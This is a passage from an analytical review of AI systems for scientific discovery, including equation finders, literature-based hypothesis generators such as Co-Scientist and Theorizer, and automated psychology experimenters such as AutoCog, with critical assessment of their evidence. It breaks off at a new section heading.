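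Checking formulas against theory favours those that agree with what people already believe. Planck's radiation formula would have failed such a check in 1900, since it contradicted classical physics. The system that Cornelio and Dash built assumes that its axioms are correct and complete, but it can compare rival sets of axioms. Given data on moving clocks, it found that none of its candidate formulas was compatible with a "Newtonian" assumption about light. In *Evolving Scientific Discovery by Unifying Data and Background Knowledge with AI Hilbert* (2023), a successor system derived Kepler's law from a list of axioms that included a false one, which it used the data to reject.

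A system called AI-Noether looks for a missing axiom. In *Bridging the Gap Between Scientific Laws Derived by AI Systems and Canonical Knowledge* (2025), it received Kepler's third law and the axioms of circular motion, but not Newton's law of gravity, which follows from them in a few steps. A body of mass m₂ that circles the centre of mass at a distance d₂ with period P needs a force of 4π²m₂d₂/P². If the other body has mass m₁ and is a distance d away, then d₂ = m₁d/(m₁ + m₂). Kepler's law in its modern form is P² = 4π²d³/(G(m₁ + m₂)). Substituting both into the expression for the force gives Newton's law, F = Gm₁m₂/d².

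This is abduction, because the system works back from a law to a premise that would account for it. But it is limited, because the researchers had already supplied the concepts of mass and force. They also used a version of Kepler's law that contains G and both masses, which depends on Newton's work. Kepler's own law relates distances and times, and nobody could derive a force from it without already having the concept of force.

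### What a network learned from orbits

A neural network trained on planetary positions starts without those concepts. When Vafa and colleagues retrained such a network to output forces, the only formulas that fit its outputs were nonsensical.

That was their second test. The first, an "inductive bias probe", was more general and examined how a network guesses when it has little data. In Newtonian mechanics, the future of a solar system depends only on its state, meaning the masses, relative positions and relative velocities of its bodies. The researchers made 100 small datasets, each with a different made-up quantity that depended only on the state. They retrained the network briefly on each dataset and looked at its guesses for other orbits. If the network had organised what it had learned around the state, it would have made similar guesses for similar states. Instead, it often made similar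 guesses for very different states and different guesses for very similar ones.

An experiment with the board game Othello suggests why. Researchers trained networks to predict moves, then retrained them to output the board. The reconstructed boards often had errors, but they frequently allowed exactly the same next moves as the real board. The networks had apparently learned little about the board beyond what they needed to predict legal moves. A network may likewise be able to predict orbits without learning about forces.

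Critics have questioned how widely the orbit result applies. The Algorithmic Bridge's *Harvard and MIT Study* objects that the network had only 109 million adjustable numbers, about a ten-thousandth as many as the largest language models, and that a bigger one might succeed. Vafa and colleagues also tested three leading models of 2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro). For each of five solar systems, a model received 450 positions and the force at ten of them, and had to estimate the force at the other 440. Most results were poor, even though Newton's law appears throughout such models' training text. But the prompt didn't identify the numbers as forces, and newer models have since replaced all three.

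Liu and colleagues found a more specific fault. The original study had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given the network each bin as a separate symbol, without indicating that bin 3,000 is next to bin 3,001. The network had to learn the order from its training data and only partly succeeded, so a circular orbit became a blurred cloud in its internal map. Without accurate distances, it was unlikely to find a law that depends on distance. Even with this fault fixed, the network encoded the force accurately only when limited to very few past positions.

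Another problem with using force as the test is that force depends on a planet's mass, which the network could not work out from the positions. In the main simulations the planets were too light to affect the sun or one another, so a heavy planet and a light one would follow the same orbit. The researchers partly made up for this by giving the network two true force values from each system it was tested on. They also tried pairs of bodies with comparable masses, where the motion depends on both masses, and again got a nonsensical formula. So the finding holds for this network, but it is not evidence that networks can't learn the law.

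### Is AI repeating the history of physics backwards?

Shalyt, Regev and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?*, see the same gap between prediction and understanding across AI work in physics. They describe three stages in the human history: ancient astronomers predicted eclipses from cycles, Kepler and others found equations that fitted the data, and physicists from Newton onwards derived such equations from principles. They argue that AI is moving in the opposite direction. Early programs such as BACON produced explicit equations, while the best-known recent systems make predictions without equations. These include AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, and GraphCast, which forecasts the weather.

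They attribute this to incentives, since large networks trained on a lot of data often predict better than anything built around a theory. They worry that such a network can't have the kind of crisis that leads to a new theory. When astronomers found that Mercury's orbit drifted, they had a specific theory that might be wrong, whereas engineers can retrain a network until its error goes away, which makes the network what Deutsch calls easy to vary.

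The historical comparison is less convincing than this worry. Shalyt and colleagues say it concerns the most visible successes, not the whole field, and researchers have continued to work on equations. They cite a formula, found by symbolic regression, that predicts the concentration of dark matter from nearby cosmic structures. AI also did not start with more understanding and then lose it. BACON rediscovered a law more than three centuries old from a table that already had the right columns, whereas AlphaFold predicted protein shapes that nobody knew. Part of the change is a move from demonstrations on solved problems to useful work on unsolved ones.

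Some subjects may have no short law to find. Shalyt and colleagues suggest that physics has so many simple laws because processes at different scales often separate, so that an astronomer can treat Jupiter as a point and ignore its storms. Where the scales don't separate, as in much of chemistry and biology, an accurate prediction without an explanation may be the best anyone can get.

Their strongest claim is that AI has not yet made a discovery in physics by introducing a new principle or mathematical framework, though it has produced new solutions and equations. In their view, the obstacle is judging which ideas are worth pursuing rather than a lack of creativity, since a large enough search turns up plenty of new ideas.

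Huang and colleagues found a small-scale version of this problem. They scored every formula each model tried, not only the one it submitted, on a scale where the best published formula gets 0.5. GPT-5.4-mini's best attempt scored 0.14 higher than its submission on average. For GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5.5, the gap was 0.03 to 0.04. Stronger models are therefore much better at choosing among their own formulas, at least when they can test them on data they already have.

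## Proposing hypotheses from the scientific literature

Equation discovery starts from a table of measurements, but most of what scientists know is scattered through millions of papers, and no one can read more than a small fraction of them. Several AI systems now read papers in bulk and propose laws or explanations. These proposals are easier to make than to test. A program can check a formula against a table within seconds, but testing a claim about cancer cells or bacteria may take months of laboratory work.

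### From a request to a law

In January 2026 the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), an American nonprofit, released Theorizer, which generates theories about a topic on request. It searches for up to 100 relevant, freely downloadable papers, and looks for more in their references if it finds too few. A language model then designs a form for the topic. If the topic were language models with an added memory, for example, the form might have spaces for the task, the kind of memory, and the results with and without it. A cheaper model fills in one form per paper. Finally GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, reads the completed forms together and writes theories, most of which contain one or two laws.

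Each law comes with a scope and a list of evidence. For example, a law might be that adding a memory to a model improves its answers about long documents. Its scope might be documents too long for the model to read at once, and its evidence would be the experiments in particular papers. The system then revises each theory to make it more specific and consistent. According to Ai2's *Theorizer* (2026), it also discards laws it judges too close to well-known claims.

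In *Generating Literature-Driven Scientific Theories at Scale*, Jansen, Clark and colleagues (2026) ran 100 requests about AI research, a field whose papers are mostly free to download, and obtained 2,856 theories from 13,744 papers. Ai2 compares the results to Kepler's laws. The comparison fits because each theory consists of a law, its scope and some evidence, and need not explain why the law holds, although the paper lists a plausible rationale among the marks of a good theory.

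### Scoring the laws against later papers

Nobody could run experiments on thousands of theories, so Jansen and colleagues used backtesting. They generated the theories from knowledge up to June 2025 and compared them with papers from the following six months. For each law, a model wrote about five predictions and specified what comparison a paper had to report to count as a test. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, then judged whether each later paper supported a prediction, contradicted it or had no bearing on it. It compared laws with papers 16,713 times, using 4,554 different papers.

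The precision of a prediction is the number of papers that support it divided by the number that either support or contradict it. A law's precision is the average precision of its tested predictions. Suppose later papers test two of a law's five predictions. Three papers support the first and one contradicts it, so its precision is 0.75. A single paper supports the second, so its precision is 1. The law's precision is the average of these two, 0.875. Recall is the share of laws for which at least one later paper tested a prediction.

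The researchers asked for accurate laws in some runs and novel ones in others. They also compared Theorizer with a model that relied on its memory alone, and had GPT-4.1 estimate how likely its own laws were to be true.

| Aim | Papers supplied | Precision | Recall | Model's own estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | No | 0.88 | 0.45 | 0.79 |
| Accuracy | Yes | 0.90 | 0.51 | 0.83 |
| Novelty | No | 0.34 | 0.04 | 0.67 |
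| Novelty | Yes | 0.61 | 0.16 | 0.76 |

Reading the papers made almost no difference to precision when the aim was accuracy. Even without them, later results supported about nine in ten of the laws GPT-4.1 wrote, probably because it chose safe ones. Published papers also favour positive results, which makes contradictions harder to find.

The papers helped a great deal when the aim was novelty, though part of the benefit may have come from newer information. GPT-4.1's training data ended in June 2024, so when the model worked from memory, it had no information about the following year's research. Its precision of 0.34 without the papers was also calculated from only 34 laws, with an average of 1.4 relevant papers each.

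The low recall is a bigger problem, because backtesting works worst for novel laws, which would matter most if they were true. These laws tend to predict results that nobody is looking for, so other researchers seldom test them by accident. Six months of research provided no evidence for or against 96% of the novel laws written from memory and 84% of those written from papers. The few that were tested were probably the closest to what people were already studying, so their precision may not apply to the rest.

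Scientists could not have relied on GPT-4.1's confidence in place of the missing evidence, especially for its novel laws. The model slightly underestimated how likely its safe laws were to be true and greatly overestimated how likely its novel ones were. It gave the novel laws it wrote from memory a 67% chance of being true, but only 34% of their tested predictions held up.

Ratings from a separate model did not settle the matter either. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated the laws' novelty from 1 to 10, and asking the system for novel laws raised the average only from 5.8 to a little over 6. But the request appeared to matter much more when models compared a sample of the laws with about 70 papers on the same topic. Among laws written from papers, the share judged to offer a new explanation of a known effect rose from 49% to 90%. Neither method could establish that a law was new to the whole field,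 and a model that judges an untested law plausible does so without any observation of the case in question.

Automating the experiments would help only if the experiments were sound. CodeScientist, an earlier Ai2 system, writes and runs its own experiments in code. Jansen and colleagues mention that only 30% of its discoveries passed an expert's code review and replication.

### Ranking hypotheses by tournament

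Most of the work in Google's Co-Scientist goes into criticising and ranking hypotheses before a person sees them. Gottweis, Weng and colleagues (2026) describe the system in *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* as a group of agents built on Gemini 2.0. A scientist writes down a research goal. One agent searches the literature and proposes hypotheses, partly by simulating debates between experts. A second reviews each hypothesis by breaking it into its assumptions and checking them separately. A third runs a tournament, comparing hypotheses in pairs and picking the winners, with simulated debates for the strongest ones. A fourth combines, simplifies or extends the leading hypotheses, and the new versions also enter the tournament. Another agent summarises the recurring criticisms and adds them to the instructions for the next round.

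The tournament uses Elo ratings, which come from chess. Every hypothesis starts at 1,200 points. In the standard formula, a hypothesis rated R₁ should beat one rated R₂ with probability 1/(1 + 10^((R₂ − R₁)/400)), so a 200-point lead gives it about a 76% chance of winning. After each match, points move from the loser to the winner, and more points move if the win was unexpected.

Across 203 research goals, the ratings of the best hypotheses kept rising as the system ran for longer. The ratings came from debates judged by Gemini, a language model, so the later hypotheses may be better science than the earlier ones, or may only be better at winning those debates.

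Human experts ranked the output of four AI systems on eleven problems, without knowing which system had produced what. Co-Scientist came first, but its average rank was 2.36 on a scale from 1 (best) to 4 (worst), and random ranking would average 2.5. The experts scored its ideas 3.64 out of 5 for novelty and 3.09 for impact.

The reviewing agent needed a search engine to recognise old ideas. It gave published ideas an average novelty score of 6.14 out of 10 when it worked from memory, and 2.38 when it could search. A language model's novelty rating is therefore weak evidence that an idea is new if the model hasn't searched the literature.

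### How a genetic element reaches new species

The best-known test of Co-Scientist concerns phages, the viruses that infect bacteria. A typical phage has a capsid, or head, which holds its DNA, and a tail, which attaches to a bacterium and determines which bacteria the phage can infect. Some stretches of DNA in bacteria, called phage satellites, spread by being packed into phage particles. One family, the capsid-forming phage-inducible chromosomal islands (cf-PICIs), can carry genes for antibiotic resistance. The microbiologist José Penadés and his colleagues at Imperial College London had found identical cf-PICIs in different bacterial species and wanted to know how they got there, since a phage usually infects a narrow range of bacteria.

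The group found in the laboratory that a cf-PICI builds its own capsid and releases it without a tail. Outside the cell, the capsid can attach to tails from various phages, including phages that infect other species. Imperial College London's *‘Microbial piracy’ uncovers new way to fight drug-resistant infections* describes the result as a hybrid virus, with the cf-PICI's DNA in its own capsid and a phage's tail that gives it access to a new species.

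Before publishing this finding, the group asked Co-Scientist how cf-PICIs could spread across species. Two days later, its top-ranked hypothesis was that cf-PICIs use tails from diverse phages to widen their host range. *AI mirrors experimental science to uncover a novel mechanism of gene transfer* (2025), the group's account of the test, assesses the five highest-ranked hypotheses and reports that some led to new lines of research in the group's laboratories.

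This is a much better result than a plausible summary of the field. The hypothesis is an explanation because it proposes a mechanism with consequences that people can check. If it is right, putting a different tail on the same capsid should change which bacteria receive the DNA. The answer had not been published at the time.

Much of it was, though. Alqurainy, Miguel-Romero and colleagues had already reported in *A widespread family of phage-inducible chromosomal islands only steals bacteriophage tails* (2023) that cf-PICIs make their own capsids and take only tails from phages. Disabling a cf-PICI's capsid and packaging genes one at a time stopped or nearly stopped it from spreading, but didn't affect the phage. They also found cf-PICIs in distantly related groups of bacteria. Penadés was a senior member of that team, and Co-Scientist's input included the paper. Horizons' *A new AI can generate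 correct hypotheses* (2025) reports that the system received the research question and the unpublished study's introduction and reference list.

So the remaining step was from "the element takes phage tails" to "the element takes tails from many kinds of phage, and so reaches new species". That is a fairly short step for anyone who knows that the tail determines the host and is asking how the element changes hosts. Penadés said in *Can Google's new research assistant AI give scientists 'superpowers'?* that "everything was already published, but in different bits". Maria Liakata, a professor of natural language processing at Queen Mary University of London, told Horizons that she was not surprised an AI could combine existing information into new knowledge, and called Google's study "more of a showcase paper".

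But Penadés's own group, which knew all the bits, did not take the step at first. In 2023 they thought that a cf-PICI could use only the tails of phages infecting the same cell. Co-Scientist may have succeeded because it overlooked this apparent limitation. This helped because the limitation was false, but a system that overlooks limitations will also propose many hypotheses that real ones rule out, and a single success doesn't show how often that happens. Penadés also said that the other AI systems his team tried failed to find the answer, some even when given the paper describing it. The models of early 2025 evidently did not take this step automatically.

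The speed comparison is less impressive than it sounds. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture machines* notes that the group had spent most of a decade on the problem. In that time the group developed the question, produced the 2023 findings that Co-Scientist built on, and ran the experiments that showed the answer was right. Co-Scientist produced a hypothesis in two days, and the group could recognise it as correct only because they had already done this work.

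### Drugs to try, and why they might work

The other tests of Co-Scientist produced simpler hypotheses. Oncologists reviewed its 30 top-ranked suggestions of existing drugs for acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer, and chose five to test on cells in the laboratory. Three inhibited the cancer cells. Some evidence already supported these candidates, and a phase II trial had found that one of them, binimetinib, had limited effect in patients whose leukaemia had returned or resisted treatment.

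The researchers then asked for drugs that nobody had tried against this leukaemia, even in the laboratory. Experts tested the top three, and only KIRA6 worked. It halved growth in the most sensitive leukaemia cells at 10 nanomoles per litre, compared with 180 in non-cancerous control cells. But two of the other three leukaemia cell types needed 870 and 1,750, which are higher doses than the one that halved growth in the control cells.

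The system's success rates of one in three and three in five are hard to judge without knowing how often drugs chosen by oncologists alone would have done as well. The hypotheses came with reasons. KIRA6 blocks IRE1α, a protein that helps cells cope with misfolded proteins, and earlier research had linked this pathway to the leukaemia. But the experiment tested only whether the drug kills the cells, which it could do for some other reason.

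Robin, from the nonprofit FutureHouse, goes further by also analysing experimental results and using them to form new hypotheses. In *Demonstrating end-to-end scientific discovery with Robin*, Rodriques, Hinks and colleagues (2026) applied it to dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of sight loss. People still did the laboratory work, unlike in systems that collect their own data.

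According to Scripps AI Enablement's *Robin (FutureHouse)*, Robin proposed strengthening phagocytosis in the retinal pigment epithelium, a layer of cells behind the retina that engulfs and digests debris shed by light-sensing cells. Robin then selected drugs that might do this, and experiments on cells confirmed the effect for one of them, ripasudil, which doctors already use for other eye conditions. Robin also proposed follow-up tests to measure which genes became more active. Its analysis of the data pointed to ABCA1, a gene for a protein that pumps cholesterol and other fats out of cells.

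Some claims in Robin's output are better supported than others. Experiments in cells showed that ripasudil increases phagocytosis. The claim that more phagocytosis would slow the disease depends on an explanation of what goes wrong in the eye, which tests on isolated cells cannot establish. ABCA1 is only a candidate for the mechanism, since a gene can become more active as a side effect. Blocking ABCA1 would directly test whether the drug needs it to increase phagocytosis.

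Ars Technica's *Two AI-based science assistants succeed with drug-retargeting tasks* (2026) described the hypotheses from both systems as largely "this drug will work for that". This description fits the leukaemia drugs but is less accurate for the work on bacterial tails. A good guess about which drug to try could save lives, but neither group has shown that yet. According to Nature Asia, the treatments would still have to go through preclinical tests and clinical trials.

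### Ideas before and after people carry them out

Most people who assess AI-generated ideas read them without testing them, and experiments by Chenglei Si and colleagues at Stanford suggest that this favours the AI. For *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), they recruited more than 100 researchers in natural language processing. Forty-nine wrote research ideas, and an agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote ideas on the same topics. A model then rewrote all the ideas in a similar style, and 79 reviewers rated them without knowing who wrote them. The AI's ideas averaged 5.64 out of 10 for novelty, and the experts' ideas averaged 4.84.

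The agent also repeated itself, and only around 200 of the roughly 4,000 ideas it generated on a topic were distinct. Jansen and colleagues also found repetition when a model wrote theories from memory, and less of it when they gave the model papers. The greenhouse calculation assumed independent answers, so repetition like this would make finding a rare idea less likely than calculated.

In *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025), Si and colleagues had 43 researchers carry out ideas from the first study. Each received an idea at random from either the experts or the AI, spent more than 100 hours on it and wrote a short paper. Reviewers then rated the papers, again without knowing where the ideas came from. Scores for novelty, excitement, effectiveness and overall quality fell significantly more for the AI's ideas than for the experts'. The AI's earlier lead disappeared, and the experts' ideas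 scored higher on many measures.

Reviewers of a proposal have to imagine its results. When the work is written up as a paper, reviewers can see whether the method beat a simple alternative and whether the comparison was fair. The AI's proposals apparently benefited more from being untested. With only 43 projects, the size of the effect is uncertain, and the model dates from 2024. Newer models may choose better ideas, but higher ratings for their proposals would not establish that.

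A newer benchmark has the same limitation. *AlphaIdeaBench* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gave eight idea-generating programs 100 research topics and a fixed budget, which included eight weeks and 200 hours of computing on specialised chips. Gemini 3.7 Flash scored the written proposals. When all eight programs used the same strong model, their proposals scored close to the maximum for validity and feasibility. But no program averaged more than 1.87 out of 5 for proposing a new setting that would force a redesign of the method.

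The researchers checked the judge's novelty scores against reviewers' comments on 600 conference papers. The reviewers hadn't scored novelty numerically, so Gemini 3.7 Flash derived scores from their comments, which means the check partly compared the model with itself. For the novelty of the problem and the method, the judge came within one point of the derived scores on 94% to 97% of papers. But the average score was close to 3, and a judge that gave every paper a 3 would be within one point of any score from 2 to 4. The scores matched exactly only about half the time.

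Zhou and colleagues also found that the language model largely determined which open problem a proposal addressed. The program built around the model mainly affected whether the proposal addressed one problem or combined several. If many laboratories used the same model to decide what to work on, they could end up pursuing the same few problems, even if their programs were quite different.

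## Choosing between theories by experiment

Psychology is one of the few sciences in which an AI system can propose a theory and test it on the same day. Many psychology experiments need only a web page and paid participants, and psychologists often write their theories of judgement and choice as short programs. An AI system can therefore recruit people, compare their answers with each theory's predictions and write a better theory.

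Machines were proposing and testing hypotheses before language models could. Adam, a robot that Ross King and colleagues presented in 2009, proposed which yeast genes code for particular enzymes and grew yeast to check. Its successor, Eve, screened potential drugs for malaria and other tropical diseases.

### Where two theories disagree

An experiment can distinguish between two theories only if they predict different results. If both predict that 70% of people will choose product A, their relative odds stay the same no matter how many people take part.

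*Breaking the barrier between theorists and experimentalists*, in The Transmitter, describes a 1964 essay in which the physicist John Platt argued that some fields advance faster than others because they test hypotheses more rigorously. He wanted scientists to set up rival hypotheses and look for the experiment that would rule one out.

Jagadish, Strittmatter and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Loop to Discover Psychological Theories with an Automated Cognitive Scientist*, automated this method. Their system, AutoCog, is a group of agents built on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. It studies a simple task in which people choose the better of two fictitious products. Several experts have rated both products, and each expert has a stated reliability (such as 95%), the probability that their rating points to the product's true quality.

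Psychologists already had three standard theories of how people make such choices. In take-the-best, a person follows the most reliable expert who rates the products differently and ignores the rest. In tallying, a person counts how many experts favour each product. In weighted adding, a person multiplies each rating by the expert's reliability and adds up the results.

Suppose one expert is 90% reliable and two are 60% reliable, and each rates each product 0 or 1. The 90% expert favours product A and the other two favour product B. Take-the-best predicts A. Tallying predicts B by two to one, and weighted adding predicts B by 1.2 to 0.9. This pair of products would help to separate take-the-best from the other two theories, but would be less useful for separating those two from each other.

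### AutoCog's cycle

The researchers give AutoCog the task, limits on what an experiment may contain, a format for theories, and two starting theories. Each theory consists of a prose description and a program that calculates the probability of choosing each product.

A separate agent advocates each theory. It proposes an experiment in which its theory should predict people's choices better than the rival does, along with a statistic to measure the difference. The statistic might be how often people side with the most reliable expert when the others disagree. Before recruiting anyone, the system simulates participants who follow each theory and checks whether the statistic would distinguish the two groups with 25 people in each. If no proposal passes, the system runs the last one anyway.

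AutoCog then publishes the experiment online and pays each participant $0.80 for about six to eight minutes' work. It calculates the statistic for the real choices and for simulated choices under each theory. Another agent, the arbiter, uses the results of all the experiments so far to decide which theory to revise, and whether it needs a better program or a complete replacement. A further agent writes up to ten candidates, and the system keeps the one whose predictions are closest to the results on average across all the experiments, so a replacement has to account for the old results as well as the latest one.

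In one demonstration, the system started with two theories, take-the-best and tallying, while the simulated participants used a third, weighted adding. The participants' choices fell between the two theories' predictions, but nearer to tallying. The arbiter concluded that people must be considering both how many experts favour a product and how reliable those experts are, and the system replaced take-the-best with weighted adding. This is a small case of abduction, although weighted adding is a textbook theory that was almost certainly in Gemini's training data.

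### Recovering hidden strategies

Nobody knows the true theory for human participants, so the researchers first tested AutoCog on simulated ones. They measured error as the squared difference between the predicted and true share of choices for product B, averaged over 24 pairs of products. When the hidden strategy was one of the three standard ones and AutoCog started from the other two, those two had an average error of 0.066. The better of AutoCog's two final theories had an error of 0.0025. When the researchers replaced three-quarters of the simulated choices with coin flips, the error rose to 0.029.

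The theories matched the choices better than they matched the hidden strategies that produced them. A model judge scored each final theory against the hidden strategy, giving 1 for the same rule and 0.5 for a recognisable variant. The average score was 0.70 without coin flips and 0.53 with the most coin flips. As with the formulas for planets and stars, a theory can predict well even if its rule is partly wrong.

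Gemini could have recalled the standard strategies from a textbook, so Jagadish and colleagues also tested six unusual ones. AutoCog recovered four of them within five cycles: alternating between the two answers, always repeating the previous answer, choosing at random, and following the least reliable expert who distinguishes the products. The researchers read the resulting theories and found the exact mechanism in at least two of three runs for each strategy.

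The other two strategies needed up to 20 cycles. In one, the simulated person looks only at the least reliable expert, and guesses when that expert rates the products equally. In the other, the person works out what take-the-best, tallying and weighted adding recommend, and leans towards the product that most of them reject. The researchers claim only that AutoCog's theories of these two strategies predicted similar choices. They report errors of 0.14 and 0.21, which are large, since a theory that always predicted an even split would have an error of at most 0.25.

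These controls show that data can lead the system away from the theories its language model would readily suggest. They are weaker evidence that it can introduce a new concept, because all six strategies are easy to state in terms of the experts' ratings, their reliabilities and the previous answer.

### Two runs with human participants

In the first run with people, experts could rate a product only 0 or 1. AutoCog ran ten experiments over five cycles, with 25 participants per experiment and 250 in total. It started with take-the-best and weighted adding, and ended with a theory in which people distort the experts' stated reliabilities. In this theory, each expert's weight is the stated reliability raised to a power γ, which differs between people.

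This theory contains the three standard ones as special or limiting cases. In the example with one 90% expert and two 60% experts, γ = 0 gives every expert a weight of 1, which is tallying, and γ = 1 gives weighted adding. With γ = 5, the 90% expert has a weight of 0.59 and the other two have 0.16 combined, so the person follows the most reliable expert, as in take-the-best.

The theory also predicted data from a study published in 2014, with an error of 0.038 compared with 0.054 for weighted adding, the best of the standard theories. Its error on AutoCog's own experiments was about 0.010, so it was much less accurate on the outside study. The theory was not new, because two earlier projects using language models had found an equivalent model. Those models became public after Gemini's knowledge cutoff, so AutoCog is unlikely to have copied them.

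For the second run, the researchers allowed graded ratings, such as 0 to 5, and started the system with take-the-best and tallying. AutoCog discarded both within two cycles and finished with two theories based on weighted adding. According to one, people are less sensitive to differences between high ratings than to equal differences between low ones. According to the other, people treat each rating as either good enough or not, depending on a threshold.

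The two theories had the same average error, 0.018, and the small difference in how well their predictions correlated with people's choices could easily have been chance. The researchers chose diminishing sensitivity after looking at plots of the predictions. The threshold theory had predicted a nearly even split for 54% of the product pairs, compared with 20% for diminishing sensitivity, so it often didn't predict a clear preference.

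### One choice by hand

Suppose four equally reliable experts rate product A at 1, 4, 2 and 2, and product B at 0, 5, 2 and 2. Both sets of ratings add up to 9, so weighted adding predicts no preference. Tallying also predicts no preference, because one expert favours A and one favours B. Take-the-best relies on the most reliable expert, and here no expert is more reliable than the others.

Diminishing sensitivity predicts a preference. If the subjective value of a rating is its square root, the totals are:

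- A: √1 + √4 + √2 + √2 ≈ 5.83
- B: √0 + √5 + √2 + √2 ≈ 5.06

A is ahead by about 0.76, because going from 0 to 1 adds 1.00 while going from 4 to 5 adds only 0.24. AutoCog's own formula, which is more flexible, adds a constant to each rating, raises the sum to a power between 0.1 and 1, and subtracts the value a rating of zero would have. With a constant of 1 and a power of 0.5, A's lead shrinks to 0.20. A power of 1 would give a straight line and no lead, but no permitted setting favours B. If people had consistently chosen B in such pairs, the theory would have failed.

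### The preregistered test

The researchers then designed a new study to test this theory. They preregistered it, meaning that they published the predictions and the planned analysis before collecting the data, which is a good standard for any such claim. There were three hypotheses:

1. When diminishing sensitivity and a standard theory predict opposite choices, people should side with diminishing sensitivity.
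2. People should prefer an advantage low on the scale to an equal advantage high on the scale, as in the example above.
3. A set of differences should affect choices less when all the ratings involved are higher.

Fifty people took part in the test of the first hypothesis and 100 in the tests of the other two. In the table, d is the average effect divided by how much it varied between participants.

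| Comparison | Result | Difference in percentage points (95% interval) | d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diminishing sensitivity v. weighted adding | 63.2% v. 36.8% of choices | 26.4 (11.1 to 41.7) | 0.49 |
| Diminishing sensitivity v. tallying | 67.8% v. 32.2% of choices | 35.6 (23.0 to 48.3) | 0.80 |
| Diminishing sensitivity v. take-the-best | 63.4% v. 36.6% of choices | 26.8 (13.1 to 40.4) | 0.56 |
| Low advantage v. chance | 58.2% v. 50% | 8.2 (4.3 to 12.1) | 0.42 |
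| Lower ratings v. higher ratings | 77.4% v. 74.5% chose the target | 2.9 (−0.3 to 6.1) | 0.18 |

The evidence for the first two hypotheses is fairly strong, though the percentages in the first three rows come from pairs chosen to make the theories disagree, so we can infer little from them about ordinary choices. The evidence for the third hypothesis is much weaker. The 95% interval for its effect includes zero, and it passed only because the researchers had preregistered a one-sided test, which is a test for an effect in the predicted direction.

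The third effect is also smaller than a square root would suggest. If A is rated 2, 0, 1, 1 and B is rated 0, 2, 1, 1, and the first expert is more reliable than the second, A's lead is proportional to √2 − √0, or 1.41. Adding 3 to every rating reduces this to √5 − √3, or 0.50, a drop of almost two-thirds. In the study, the share of people choosing the target product fell by only about three percentage points. Either the true curve is much straighter than a square root, or most participants chose so consistently that a smaller lead made little difference.

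More seriously, the study left out the threshold theory, which had tied with the winner. A person who considers any rating of 1 or more good enough would also choose 1, 4, 2, 2 over product B's 0, 5, 2, 2, because only B has an unsatisfactory rating. If most people's thresholds are low, the threshold theory predicts the same direction as the winner for the second and third hypotheses. An experiment that distinguished the threshold theory from the winner would have been a better use of AutoCog's method than another comparison with tallying, which the system had already discarded.

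### How much of the finding is original

Jagadish and colleagues call diminishing sensitivity "a new and confirmed fact about how people decide", and acknowledge that it echoes prospect theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979. In that theory, a gain of $100 matters less to someone who has already gained $1,000 than to someone who has gained nothing. An older approach, multi-attribute utility theory, also lets the value of each feature of a product follow a curve. So the concept was well known, and Gemini's training text would have included many discussions of it. The new part was apparently applying it to ratings from experts whose reliability people have been told. This is a small extension of existing ideas, though it came with a prediction that could have failed.

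People also set up the conditions for the discovery. Ratings of only 0 and 1 cannot distinguish a curve from a straight line, because a straight line fits any two points. AutoCog could find diminishing sensitivity only after the researchers allowed graded ratings. It then chose the particular ratings and reliabilities, the statistics and the replacement theories without help. Gregory, Gomes and colleagues, including Ross King, observe in a review that people still decide what counts as a satisfactory explanation, even when most of the cycle runs automatically. People did so here when they broke the tie.

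AutoCog's theory explains people's choices only in a limited sense. It proposes a step in their thinking that accounts for the choices and yields predictions for new cases, but it doesn't explain why the curve bends. The system checks that a theory's program runs and fits the data, but not that the program does what the prose describes, so a reader who finds the prose convincing still has to compare it with the code.

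The researchers believe AutoCog is the first autonomous system to discover theories of human cognition directly from human behaviour. *AutoRA* (Musslick, Andrew and colleagues, 2024) had already introduced the software that AutoCog uses to run its experiments online, and Chandramouli, Kachergis and Jagadish (2026) had tried a similar contest between theories on simulated participants. *Virtuous Machines* (Wehr, Rideaux and colleagues, 2025) had presented an AI system for carrying out scientific research and applied it to psychology. The claim to be first therefore depends on AutoCog repeatedly revising theories in response to new human data.

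### Better predictions from longer theories

In *AUTO-PSYCH* (2026), Prystawski, Mukherjee and colleagues at Stanford built a similar system and applied it to three subjects. The first is which sequences of coin flips look random. To most people, HTHTHTHT looks less random than HTTHHHTH, although a fair coin is equally likely to produce either. The second is how people guess which of several pictures a speaker means by a single word. The third is the number game, in which people see a few numbers, such as 2, 8, 16 and 32, and judge whether another number belongs with them.

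Auto-Psych can compare many theories at once. It chooses questions by expected information gain, which is the current uncertainty about which theory is right minus the average uncertainty that would remain after people answer. Two equally likely theories give one bit of uncertainty. If one predicts a 90% chance of a "yes" and the other predicts 10%, a single answer leaves 0.47 bits on average, a gain of 0.53 bits. If both predict the same percentage, the gain is zero.

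Like AutoCog, the system recovered hidden strategies from simulated data, including deliberately implausible ones such as judging a sequence more random if it has more heads. It recovered the implausible strategies at least as well as theories from the scientific literature, probably because they were simpler. In all three subject areas, it also found models that predicted people's answers better than the ones it started with. For the number game, it chose which responses to reveal from an existing set of 272,700 instead of recruiting participants.

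The researchers preregistered a test of the picture-guessing models with 1,108 new participants. Each of three runs had produced a best model, and only two of the three predicted the new answers significantly better than the best starting model. The most accurate model had 17 adjustable parameters, while the starting models that the system had helped to select had at most seven. AutoCog's theory of diminishing sensitivity has four, and most people could understand it from a sentence.

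To find out how much of this complexity was necessary, Prystawski and colleagues removed one mechanism at a time. Removing the first five from the picture-guessing model barely changed its predictions. One of the five depended on whether a picture was in colour, but all the pictures were in colour. Further removals soon made the predictions worse, and even the reduced model had more parameters than any starting model. Its success with new participants shows that the extra detail captured something real about their behaviour, but the researchers concede that such models may not give psychologists a satisfying explanation.

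### Choosing experiments at random

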